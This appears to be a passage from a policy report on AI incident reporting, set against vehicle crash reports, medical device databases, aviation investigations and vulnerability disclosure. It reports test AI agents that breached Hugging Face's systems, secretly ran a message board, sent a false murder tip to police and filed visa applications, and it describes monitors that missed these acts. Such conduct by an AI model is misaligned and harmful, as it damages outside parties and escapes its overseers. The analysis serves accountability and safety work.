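News reports disagree about whether the White House has offered AI developers such protection. Stan reported that the Super Intelligence Force, which had warned developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", met on 12 November 2026 and discussed limits on liability. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that officials had asked agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, with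 a possible extension, to encourage AI companies to report serious ones. Bloomberg's source was an administration official who asked not to be named.

Two other accounts describe help for the victims of attacks. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, writes that the Force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. The passage he quotes refers to organisations that had "reasonable protections in place" a short time ago. CNA, citing an administration spokesperson, says the Force discussed how critical infrastructure providers could come forward without fear of legal consequences. The spokesperson listed the work on reporting standards for AI developers separately.

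The recommendation therefore most likely covers victims of attacks. The reasoning Geller quotes makes sense for a bank that an AI-assisted attacker has broken into, but not for the developer of the attacking agent. An AI company would presumably qualify if someone attacked its systems, which may be why the accounts differ. On this reading, the relief would have helped Hugging Face in July but not OpenAI. The recommendation is also only a request to agencies, so it does not bind state attorneys general or stop private lawsuits.

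### Does immunity make companies careless?

Critics reply that a company has less reason to prevent an incident if a report will spare it the consequences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September that "the best way to guarantee safety" was to make developers liable for what they build, and complained that they were asking for liability shields or antitrust waivers instead. Uren (2026), in *Bring On the AI Lawsuits*, supports him and describes the recent break-ins as closer to foreseeable failures that reasonable controls would have prevented. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* makes a similar case against a Senate bill, separate from the Force's recommendation, that would shield large technology firms.

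There is evidence on both sides. The drop in identity theft complaints under breach reporting laws supports the critics. On the other side, American service members could not sue over treatment in military hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019) found in *Defensive Medicine* that doctors there spent about 5% less on inpatient care for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. But doctors have professional standards and see their patients, whereas an AI developer may never meet the people its agents affect, and it gains commercially by moving faster than its rivals.

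The objection is much stronger against protecting the conduct behind an incident than against protecting the report of it. If a company can still be fined on evidence other than its report, it keeps most of its reason to prevent incidents and risks less by reporting them. However, it is difficult to prove later that the other evidence did not come from the report. Regulators could reduce that problem by requiring developers to preserve the logs before they write the report.

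### What would settle the question

A useful trial would vary publication and leniency separately. A regulator could randomly assign development teams at several AI companies to one of four rules for reporting near misses, and tell them the rule in advance:

| | No leniency for reporting | Leniency for prompt reports of honest mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Report stays confidential** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
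| **De-identified report is published** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Independent reviewers would then search a random sample of each team's transcripts for near misses. This would show how many events people could have reported, which the Danish study lacked. The main result would be the share of these near misses that each group reported. Reviewers who did not know which rule applied could also score how fully each report explained the cause. If groups 3 and 4 reported as often and as candidly as groups 1 and 2, the case against publishing de-identified reports would be very weak. The experiment could also add a group whose reports name the company, since de-identification may not hide it.

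The trial would test only part of the fear of legal consequences, because a regulator can waive its own penalties but usually cannot stop a private lawsuit. Teams in one company talk to one another and share the same lawyers, which could blur the differences between groups. The reviewers would also miss some events, as Anthropic did when it searched its own transcripts. Every team might report more than usual because it knew outsiders would check, but that would affect all four groups, so comparing them would still be informative.

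## What redaction, summaries and divided custody remove

Even when people keep reporting incidents, the records that reach outsiders may contain too little detail to study. Custodians usually remove particular parts of a record, and each missing part rules out a different kind of research.

| Missing element | What a researcher can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Narrative | Work out the sequence of events, or find a cause that the form has no box for |
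| Date | Match the report to a police file, the weather or a software release |
| Product version | Tell whether an update caused a fault or repaired it |
| Denominator (how much people used the system) | Calculate a rate, or compare two products fairly |
| Link between reports | Avoid counting one event twice, or notice that a company changed its account |

California's yearly summary could lack all five. Two older American databases, on automated vehicles and medical devices, lack only some of them, and researchers have had years to study how much the missing information matters.

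### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes. Its Standing General Order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver stays attentive. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

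NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current rules. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an air bag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needed towing. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck something.

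The 2025 amendment, in force since 16 June that year, was meant to reduce paperwork. A tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable, as Consumer Reports pointed out. Comparisons of 2024 with 2026 therefore need to exclude crashes that were reported only because of a tow-away, or the rule change will look like an improvement in safety. When a crash involves several companies, usually only one now has to report it, unless another has materially different information. This reduces double counting, but it also means readers lose a second account to check against the first, as they can with the two accounts that Trajectory and Epoch published.

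NHTSA decided that almost nothing on the form is a business secret. It told companies that it would publish the rest and gave them no assurance of confidentiality, citing the *Food Marketing Institute* ruling on confidential commercial information. Companies may claim secrecy for only three fields:

- the version of the driving system
- whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which its maker intends the system to work
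- the narrative

To keep a crash narrative confidential, a company must put brackets around the specific passages and send a letter justifying the claim. NHTSA asks for narrow claims, but it keeps the bracketed text confidential until its chief counsel rules on it, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where it publishes the data. A company that brackets the whole narrative therefore keeps all of it confidential from the day it files until that ruling.

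To protect privacy, NHTSA itself also withholds the last six characters of the vehicle identification number and reduces each date to the month and year. It adds identifiers that link reports about the same crash or the same vehicle, but these can fail when the vehicle identification number is missing or wrong. Companies do not have to state how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

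### What Tesla withheld

Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance crash reports, roughly 85% of the industry's total. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports and had nearly always redacted the software version and operating domain too. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives. Researchers can therefore read how a crash unfolded in only about 15% of the industry's reports, nearly all of them about other companies' systems. Lambert accepts that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with assistance than anyone else's, so the high count alone does not show that Tesla's system is more dangerous.

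Redaction is most frustrating when the remaining fields raise an obvious question. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deadly crashes in which Teslas with driver assistance engaged were stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons, so the reports don't show whether the system braked for nothing, the driver stopped, or the car broke down.

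In February 2026, while Tesla was still withholding the narratives from its robotaxi crash reports, CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* could give few details of the five latest crashes. The cars had hit another vehicle or a fixed object, and the reports listed no injuries. By May Tesla had released all 17 narratives, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault. The redactions had therefore also hidden evidence in Tesla's favour.

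The narratives also revealed to outsiders that at least two crashes happened while a remote human operator was driving, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. One operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence, and another hit a construction barricade at about 9 miles per hour. A reader who saw only "fixed object" would naturally have blamed the software.

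For a third such crash, in Houston, Tesla recorded the remote driver in one of the form's fixed fields, so researchers can now find such a case without reading the narrative. Electrek (2026) notes that researchers still cannot calculate how risky remote driving is, because Tesla does not disclose how often operators take over.

### Working around the gaps

Lambert has tried to recover some of the missing information by matching Tesla's redacted reports to local press coverage of fatal crashes. The reports still give the city, month, vehicle, type of road, speed before the crash and time of day. He converts the time to the local time zone and looks for a crash that fits all these details. The method is slow but sensible. Because it depends on press coverage, the cases he confirms are not a representative sample. His matches also suggest that removing the day from a report does little to protect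 privacy when the death has already been in the news.

The crash date and the software version can partly replace each other. If a company redacts the version, a researcher could try to infer it from the crash date and the update dates. Knowing only the month of the crash is often too imprecise for this, since an update may arrive mid-month and reach different cars on different days.

The missing denominator causes larger errors. *Elon Musk's biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) reports an estimate by Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers. Electrek divided about 800,000 paid miles by 14 crashes, but robotaxis also drive without paying passengers. If they drove as many unpaid miles as paid ones, the figure would be one crash every 114,000 miles. If the 14 crashes also included both that happened under remote control,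 excluding those two would make it one every 133,000 miles. At that rate, the robotaxis would still crash more often than human drivers, but less than twice as often.

Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing crashes with other crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance against 35,133 crashes of human-driven ones. Crashes at dawn or dusk were about five times as common among the automated vehicles as among comparable human-driven ones. This suggests where the technology struggles, but comparing crashes alone cannot show how often either kind of vehicle crashes per mile.

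A company has to report only the crashes it learns about, so even the crash count depends on how hard it looks. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* cites the NTSB's finding that Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of another from NTSB investigators a month after it happened. Ford was collecting data from its cars, but for other purposes. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it crash data will report more crashes than one whose cars do not, even if its system is safer.

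The Department of Transportation has asked to extend the collection of these reports. Consumer Reports supports the extension but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. It also wants companies that can receive data from their vehicles to be required to check that data for crashes.

### Medical devices and the hidden summaries

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a public database of medical device reports called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients may report voluntarily. An entry normally names the device and includes a narrative from which the FDA has removed trade secrets and personal details.

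From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers report well-known problems through alternative summary reporting. Every quarter, the company sent a spreadsheet with a row of codes for each event and no narrative. This spared FDA reviewers thousands of nearly identical reports about problems they already understood, but the spreadsheets went into an internal file instead of MAUDE. Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News reported in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019) that at least 1.1 million events had gone into that file since 2016.

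Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, were among the devices covered. In 2016 MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the internal file received nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Jewett reports that after a stapler locked up during an operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. More than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

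Kwazneski was worse off than someone reading Tesla's redacted reports, who can see that something is missing and roughly where. He didn't know the other file existed, so he had no reason to request it, and even an accurate count from MAUDE would have made staplers look far safer than they were.

The FDA ended the scheme in 2019 and published the old files, which covered about 5.7 million events since 1999. Researchers could then count the events but could not recover narratives the companies had never submitted.

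Another summary scheme, which began in 2018, is considerably better. Manufacturers of eligible devices may combine similar malfunctions into one quarterly report, but they must still report every death and serious injury individually, and normally any new type of malfunction. A summary may not mix different models or problems, and it goes into MAUDE with a narrative and the number of events it covers. Researchers must add up those numbers, because counting the entries would give far too low a total. The summaries omit the exact date of each malfunction and any small details that distinguished one case from the rest. MAUDE also has no denominator, and the FDA warns users not to calculate rates from it.

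### The dispute over narratives

Tesla's critics want more narrative, but *Beyond Predictable Paths*, the September 2026 paper on security incidents involving AI agents, proposes replacing it with broad categories in standard reports. Free text can easily reveal a person, a customer or a business secret, even after the names are deleted. With categories, a custodian could suppress very small totals or add random noise to them to hide the details of any single incident. The paper also warns that a company that knew the release rules could file carefully crafted reports and compare them with the published totals to learn about a competitor's incident.

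Accident analysts depend on the narrative text that this approach would remove. Lalani and colleagues (2021) searched MAUDE's narratives for words suggesting that a patient had died. They estimated that 23% of the reports describing a death were labelled as something else, such as an injury or malfunction. Anyone relying on the labels alone would have missed about 31,500 reports of deaths.

A fixed category can also be accurate but misleading. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a private registry, classifies a September 2026 event in Dallas as a crash with "other fixed object". According to the narrative, the robotaxi drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 miles per hour, and a passenger later claimed to have sought medical care. A researcher studying how robotaxis handle damaged roads would not find this case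 by its category.

Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a classification by technology that predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and would now put most incidents under "other". Researchers need the narratives, not just the old codes, to sort old cases into new categories.

Privacy is a serious concern, but removing the narrative does not resolve it. Lambert identified crashes from the city, time and vehicle in reports whose narratives Tesla had blacked out. To prevent that, a custodian would have to blur those fields too. *Beyond Predictable Paths* acknowledges that rare combinations of categories may either identify someone or disappear under the protections. A new kind of failure is likely to first appear as a rare combination, so these protections would tend to hide the cases that matter most for discovering new failures.

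The argument for narratives therefore seems stronger for AI agents. Codes work well for counting problems that people already understand, but nobody yet knows which categories an agent incident form will need. The paper still recommends that companies record far more than a narrative, including every message, tool call and change to the agent's memory, so the dispute is mainly about what general readers receive. NASA's practice of publishing de-identified narratives is a workable compromise, even if it would not always conceal the developer's identity. The limit of thirty quoted passages at OpenAI was a cruder compromise of the same sort.

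### Designing a better form

Sidhu and colleagues propose a form with both fixed categories and free text. The reporter ticks the suspected contributing factors and also describes them in words. In a separate box, the reporter is asked to describe what the system did and leave out causal explanations. A reader who doubts the company's explanation of the cause can still use its description of events.

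The European Commission's template includes an "end date", which could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. In their form, Sidhu and colleagues define it as the day the system returned to normal, and ask separately when the incident began and when someone detected it. The reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown, so a researcher could tell which dates are reliable enough to compare with software updates.

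Every report must give the model's name and version. The body that receives the first report assigns it an identifier, which the company repeats in its follow-up and final reports. If the reports were published with these details, outsiders could see whether the investigation changed the first explanation.

The form records how many people an incident affected but not how many used the system, so readers can't calculate a rate from it. A developer could probably add the number of tasks its agents had attempted with that model version in the same month. If the exact number was commercially sensitive, a range would still allow a rough rate. The identifier also links only successive reports from the same reporter, so if two companies described the same fault, a reader might not be able to connect their reports.

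### An illustration of divided custody

Even perfect reports are less useful when scattered. AI incident reports may go to offices in California, New York and Illinois, to the EU's AI Office or to federal agencies, while each developer keeps its own files. The following example uses invented numbers to show what researchers can lose when reports are divided this way.

Suppose a particular failure appears in 1 of every 500 reports, and an analyst needs three cases to recognise it. Four custodians hold 1,000 reports each, and the failure is equally common in all four collections.

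Each custodian should expect 1,000 ÷ 500 = 2 cases, but by chance it may have more or fewer. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare, independent events, gives the probability of exactly *k* cases when the expected number is λ:

P(*k*) = e^(−λ) × λ^*k* ÷ *k*!

1. **One custodian.** With λ = 2, the probabilities of zero, one and two cases are 0.135, 0.271 and 0.271. They add up to 0.677, so the chance of at least three cases is 1 − 0.677 = 0.32.
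2. **One pool of 4,000 reports.** Now λ = 8. The probabilities of zero, one and two cases are 0.0003, 0.0027 and 0.0107, which add up to about 0.014. The chance of at least three is 0.99.
3. **Four custodians that never compare reports.** Each misses the failure with probability 0.677. All four miss it with probability 0.677⁴ = 0.21, so the chance that at least one sees it is 0.79.

The figure of 0.79 overstates how well the divided arrangement works, because a custodian that recognises the failure may not tell the others. The chance that all four recognise it on their own is only about 1%. In 1974 United Airlines knew about the misunderstanding that later led the TWA crew to fly into a mountain near Dulles, but TWA did not. An outside researcher with access to just one of the four collections would have a 0.32 chance of finding the failure.

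Redaction can cancel the benefit of pooling. Suppose the pool contains all 4,000 reports, but redaction has removed the passage an analyst needs to recognise a relevant case from half of those cases. The expected number of recognisable cases falls from 8 to 4, and the chance of finding at least three falls from 0.99 to 0.76, slightly lower than if the reports were complete but divided among four custodians.

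This result assumes that the failure is spread evenly. If it occurred only in one developer's product, and all of that developer's reports went to one custodian, that custodian would expect to receive all eight cases and would almost certainly notice the failure without pooling. Pooling is most useful for faults that several companies share, perhaps because they use the same model or tool.

A pool also needs reliable links between reports. A developer covered by all three state laws might file the same incident in each state, and an analyst who could not match the copies would count one incident as three.

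## What delay costs and when it is justified

Even a complete record can reach outside researchers too late to be much use. The time between an incident and a usable record falls into four intervals:

1. from the event to detection, when someone at the custodian first notices it
2. from detection to notice, when the custodian tells the people affected or an authority
3. from notice to public disclosure
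4. from public disclosure to usable data, meaning enough factual evidence for an outsider to check the custodian's explanation

Engineers and monitoring tools determine how soon a company notices an incident, while managers and lawyers have more influence over when it tells anyone. The deadlines in the American state laws start at discovery or later, so they don't limit how long a company can take to notice an incident.

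### The 2026 cases

The figures in brackets count the days since the previous stage.

| Case | Event | Detected | Affected party or authority told | Public told | Usable data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 19 July (8) | 21 July (2) | 21 July (0) | 26 August (36) |
| Earlier signals at OpenAI | 26 May | Late May | No notice known before the breach | Early August, in part | 26 August |
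| Anthropic's three breached organisations | April onwards | After 23 July | Date unclear | 30 July | Logs still withheld on 2 September |
| Visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026, or May and August 2026 | Probably after 23 July | 8 October | 9 October (1) | Partial account on 9 October |
| Philadelphia police tip | 18 July | 28 September (72) | 7 October (9) | 9 October (2) | Partial account on 9 October |
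| German wiki | From May, for about two months | Weeks before 4 September | European Commission, by 7 September | 4 September | 4 September, from the wiki's own pages |
| Epoch AI's website | 20 October | 20 October (0) | 21 October (1) | 13 November (23) | 13 November (0) |

In the Philadelphia case, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website. A spam filter stopped it before investigators saw it. The police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police actually heard after 81 days, and Anthropic itself did not know about the tip for the first 72. Even if the tip had been reportable in New York, the state's 72-hour deadline could have shortened only the nine days after Anthropic found out.

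The length of the delay in the Hugging Face case depends on whose knowledge it is measured from. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A security alert at OpenAI on 19 July led its staff to the agents. They connected the agents to the breach on 20 July and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

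The wiki case has the least certain dates. NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a syndicated Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who said OpenAI officials had known about the activity for weeks. Outside researchers found it in late August and published on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the activity the next day but did not say when it had learned of it. The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI told the regulator before or after journalists started asking.

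Epoch's case went much faster because both organisations checked their own records promptly. Most of the other cases were discovered in reviews weeks or months later. A deadline that starts at discovery does not encourage such reviews.

### Aviation's clocks

Annex 13 sets a date for each stage of an air accident investigation. After an accident to an aircraft heavier than 2,250 kilograms, the investigating country must normally send a preliminary report within 30 days to ICAO and the other countries involved, such as the one where the aircraft was built. It does not have to publish that report, though many countries do. It should publish the final report within 12 months if possible. If it misses that date, it must publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident, describing the investigation's progress and any safety issues it has found.

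ICAO cannot fine a country for missing these dates, and many countries miss them. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reported in early 2025 that countries had published final reports on only 57% of accidents from 2018 to 2023. The share ranged from 75% in North Asia to 20% in Africa. In an earlier count of 214 accidents from 2018 to 2022, IATA found 96 reports, only 31 of which had come out within a year. Both counts include recent accidents that countries were still investigating, so the share that eventually get a published report will be higher.

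American investigations are slow but usually finish. The NTSB tells the public to expect a final report in 12 to 24 months, and the Austin investigation was typical at 16 months. In 2021, more than 400 of the board's investigations had been open for over two years, but it has since largely cleared that backlog.

Aviation loses time in releasing evidence, while AI loses it in detecting incidents. The NTSB learned of the Austin near miss the same day but took almost ten months to release the evidence. OpenAI took eight days to notice its agents' attack, but it published a technical report 36 days after admitting responsibility. That was fast, although the report was OpenAI's own account with selected quotations from the agents, not a file of evidence like the Austin docket.

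Aviation investigators also warn people before the final report is finished. Annex 13 requires them to recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of an investigation. Six weeks after the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, and long before it had decided what caused the collision, the NTSB asked the FAA to close a nearby helicopter route whenever certain runways were in use.

### How delay does harm

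The most serious harm from delay is another incident caused by the same fault. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. Investigators published a preliminary report within about 30 days. That December, the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its service life if Boeing did not correct the flight control software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The public learned of the estimate at a congressional hearing nine months later. Foreign regulators might have grounded the aircraft sooner if they had seen the estimate, though some would probably have trusted the FAA's judgement anyway.

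An internal OpenAI team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the internet. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, although the team that saw the first signs had noticed some of this communication. OpenAI later acknowledged that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). The company now has a system that automatically pages researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous.

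That delay happened inside one company, and a duty to inform the public would not have directly prevented it. But a disclosure can make other companies check their own systems. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and found three breaches of its own. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, pointed out that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. If OpenAI had understood and shared what its team saw in late May, Anthropic might have started its review in time to prevent another of the three, which happened in June.

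Late detection also leaves faulty tests running. Anthropic ended the automated process behind the Philadelphia tip only after it discovered the tip. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its safeguards work, according to HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*.

Evidence disappears during a delay. Anthropic still had the Philadelphia transcript after 72 days because the model was running in one of its own tests. Under the 30-day default that Ezell and colleagues described for customers' data, a similar transcript from a customer's agent would already have been deleted. The affected organisation may lose its records too. A small website might keep visitor logs for only a few weeks, and its owner has no reason to save them until someone explains what happened. If the developer waits, investigators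 may have only the developer's records.

Developers also replace models every few months, and an old version may be impossible to run by the time an outsider asks for it. METR could not test the main model in the Hugging Face case because OpenAI had already encrypted it. Storing the weights helps, but the agent's environment changes as well. To repeat the visa test properly, an investigator would need both the model and the practice form as it was when it failed to load.

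Finally, officials may act on the first account they hear. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force's first action, a demand for immediate disclosure, was prompted by the visa applications and came one day after Anthropic contacted officials. Published accounts still disagreed about basic dates. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), citing a State Department official, dates 19 of the 20 forms to August 2025, while HuffPost dates them to August 2026.

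The policy lesson depends heavily on the year the model sent the forms. If it sent them in August 2025, Anthropic failed to notice them for about a year, so officials should concentrate on detection. If it sent them in August 2026, Anthropic had already found three breaches and begun checking its tests, which would be a worse sign about the company's safeguards. Anyone with the dated transcripts could determine the year in minutes.

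After the Hugging Face breach, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases. Nolan reports that, according to Ryan, OpenAI refused to answer. If the unnamed sources are right about when OpenAI learned of the wiki, Congress spent part of the summer discussing a single breach while the company knew about a second episode.

### When delay is justified

Early accounts are often wrong, and a mistake can harm someone who did nothing wrong. Hugging Face's first notice described access to limited datasets and credentials. Its fuller account on 27 July added the timeline and the customer content involved, and later edits corrected the stated length of the attack. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company also corrected what it had written about other parties on 30 July, making clear that the maintainers of the security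 test had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it. Readers of the earlier version could have blamed the maintainers unfairly.

Dubach nevertheless thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty, and this seems correct. Hugging Face reported what it knew, admitted it was still assessing the effects, and corrected itself openly. Waiting until 30 July would have avoided the mistake but left its customers uninformed for two weeks.

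The case for waiting is stronger when an investigator wants to explain why something happened. If a law had forced METR to publish on 10 August, before OpenAI had supplied most of the transcripts, its report would have been worse. Analysis can also take longer for unexpected reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, two of Anthropic's models refused to help Hugging Face study its attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face had to find another model.

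Victims need time to repair their systems, and publishing the details of an open security hole invites more attacks. This justifies withholding technical details from the public for a while, but not from the victim, who can't begin repairs without them. It is also a weak reason for delay in the case of the false police tip, which involved no security hole.

Prosecutors sometimes ask for secrecy so that suspects don't destroy evidence and witnesses don't adjust their stories to match the news. These are good reasons to delay release if a person used an AI agent to commit fraud. They are weaker when an agent acted without instruction during a company's own test, because the company already knows about the investigation and holds most of the evidence. An order to preserve the logs would protect the case better than secrecy.

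A company can also delay by saying that its review is unfinished. Fortune (2026) reported that in July OpenAI promised a technical report once its review was complete but gave no timetable. OpenAI published the report about a month later. Another company could make the same promise and never publish, and outsiders would have no missed deadline to complain about.

American securities law limits how long disclosure can be delayed for law enforcement. Listed companies have a four-business-day deadline for disclosing a material cybersecurity incident. The Attorney General can extend it by 30 days if disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, then by another 30, and by a final 60 in extraordinary national security cases. A company cannot grant itself any of these extensions, and any further delay would need a special order from the securities regulator.

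### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a well-tested practice in software security, ends a delay on a fixed date. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker and sets a deadline for publishing it. The maker can repair the flaw before then, but failing to repair it does not by itself postpone publication.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker releases a fix in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install it. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway, though it may allow a short grace period when a fix is nearly ready. When attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the maker has seven days. The CERT Coordination Center, a research group at Carnegie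 Mellon University that handles many reports of software flaws, allows 45 days.

Fixed deadlines appear to speed up repairs. By Google's figures, software makers took an average of 52 days to repair the flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Other improvements in the industry could explain part of the drop. Arora and colleagues (2010) studied the effect of disclosure more directly and found that makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a repair at any given moment once a flaw was public.

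Publication can also do harm. In a 2006 study, Arora and colleagues watched attacks on decoy computers and found that attacks jumped when a maker repaired a previously secret flaw, probably because attackers could study the repair. Project Zero's extra 30 days can't prevent that jump, but they give users time to install the repair before the team publishes a fuller explanation.

In 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces, within a week of reporting a flaw, which company and product are affected and when the deadline expires. It gives no technical details at that stage. An AI developer could similarly announce promptly that an incident had occurred, which model was involved and when it would release the evidence. Outsiders would then know what to ask for and when it was overdue.

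Software and AI differ in who controls the deadline for disclosure. In software, the person who finds the flaw sets the deadline and usually doesn't work for the company at fault. An AI developer is often the first to discover its own incident, holds the record and decides when to publish. Someone else, such as a regulator or the victim, would need the power to enforce the deadline. The deadline also couldn't depend on a complete repair, because a developer may not know for months whether new training has removed a behaviour.

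A deadline's starting date matters as much as its length. If OpenAI had faced a 90-day deadline starting on 26 May, around the time its internal team saw the first signs, the deadline would have expired on 24 August, six weeks after the Hugging Face breach and two days before OpenAI published its report. A 45-day deadline would have expired on 10 July, one day before agents ran code on Hugging Face's systems. Ninety days may be reasonable for releasing evidence to researchers, but a warning that other companies can act on has to reach them within days.

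## What outside researchers have found in incident records

Outside researchers will rarely provide the warnings that other companies need within days. The best-known outside studies of accidents appeared six to 31 years after the events, usually after officials had named a cause. They are worth the wait only if they found something the officials missed.

Supporters of open records can point to four such studies. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) examined a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) covered accidents and false warnings in American nuclear forces. Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examined why NASA launched a space shuttle that broke apart and killed its crew of seven. Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000) studied how American fighters came to shoot down two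 American helicopters over Iraq.

| Study | Main records | How the researcher got them | Time since the events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveson and Turner | Regulators' files and memos, company letters, sworn testimony | From American and Canadian agencies and from lawsuits | 6 to 8 years |
| Sagan | Military histories and logs, interviews with officers | Freedom of information requests, archives and personal contact | Up to 31 years |
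| Vaughan | The official commission's documents and interview transcripts | The US National Archives | 10 years |
| Snook | The Air Force's accident investigation and later inquiries | The releasable record, which military privilege does not cover | 6 years |

All four studies were based mainly on the letters, logs and interviews behind a final report. The researchers needed these records to check the conclusions drawn from them.

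### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. It used a beam current about a hundred times stronger for X-rays, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the radiation. In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed her mistake and quickly changed it to "e". The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and its software could miss a change made during that time. The patient, whose doctor had prescribed 180 rads, may have received 25,000 in less than a second. The same thing happened to another patient three weeks later, and both men died.

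Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, discovered this fault, not Leveson and Turner. After the second overdose, he sat down with the operator and repeated her keystrokes until he could produce the error at will. The next day, an engineer from the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), said he could not reproduce it. He succeeded only after Hager explained that the keystrokes had to be typed fast.

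The article's contribution came from reading files from several hospitals and two governments together. In January 1986, a hospital in Yakima, Washington, wrote to AECL about a patient with strange striped burns. The company replied that its machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases. But a patient in Georgia had already sued AECL over an overdose, and the company had modified its machines after an injury in Hamilton, Ontario. No hospital could see this pattern from its own records. The FDA was not much better informed. According to a congressional audit that the article cites, it knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

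AECL blamed a faulty switch for the Hamilton injury, although it could not reproduce the fault. It then told hospitals that the new switch design made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Yakima physicist later cited this claim as a reason staff had not suspected the machine. AECL's original safety analysis had left out programming errors, and it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion without explaining the figure.

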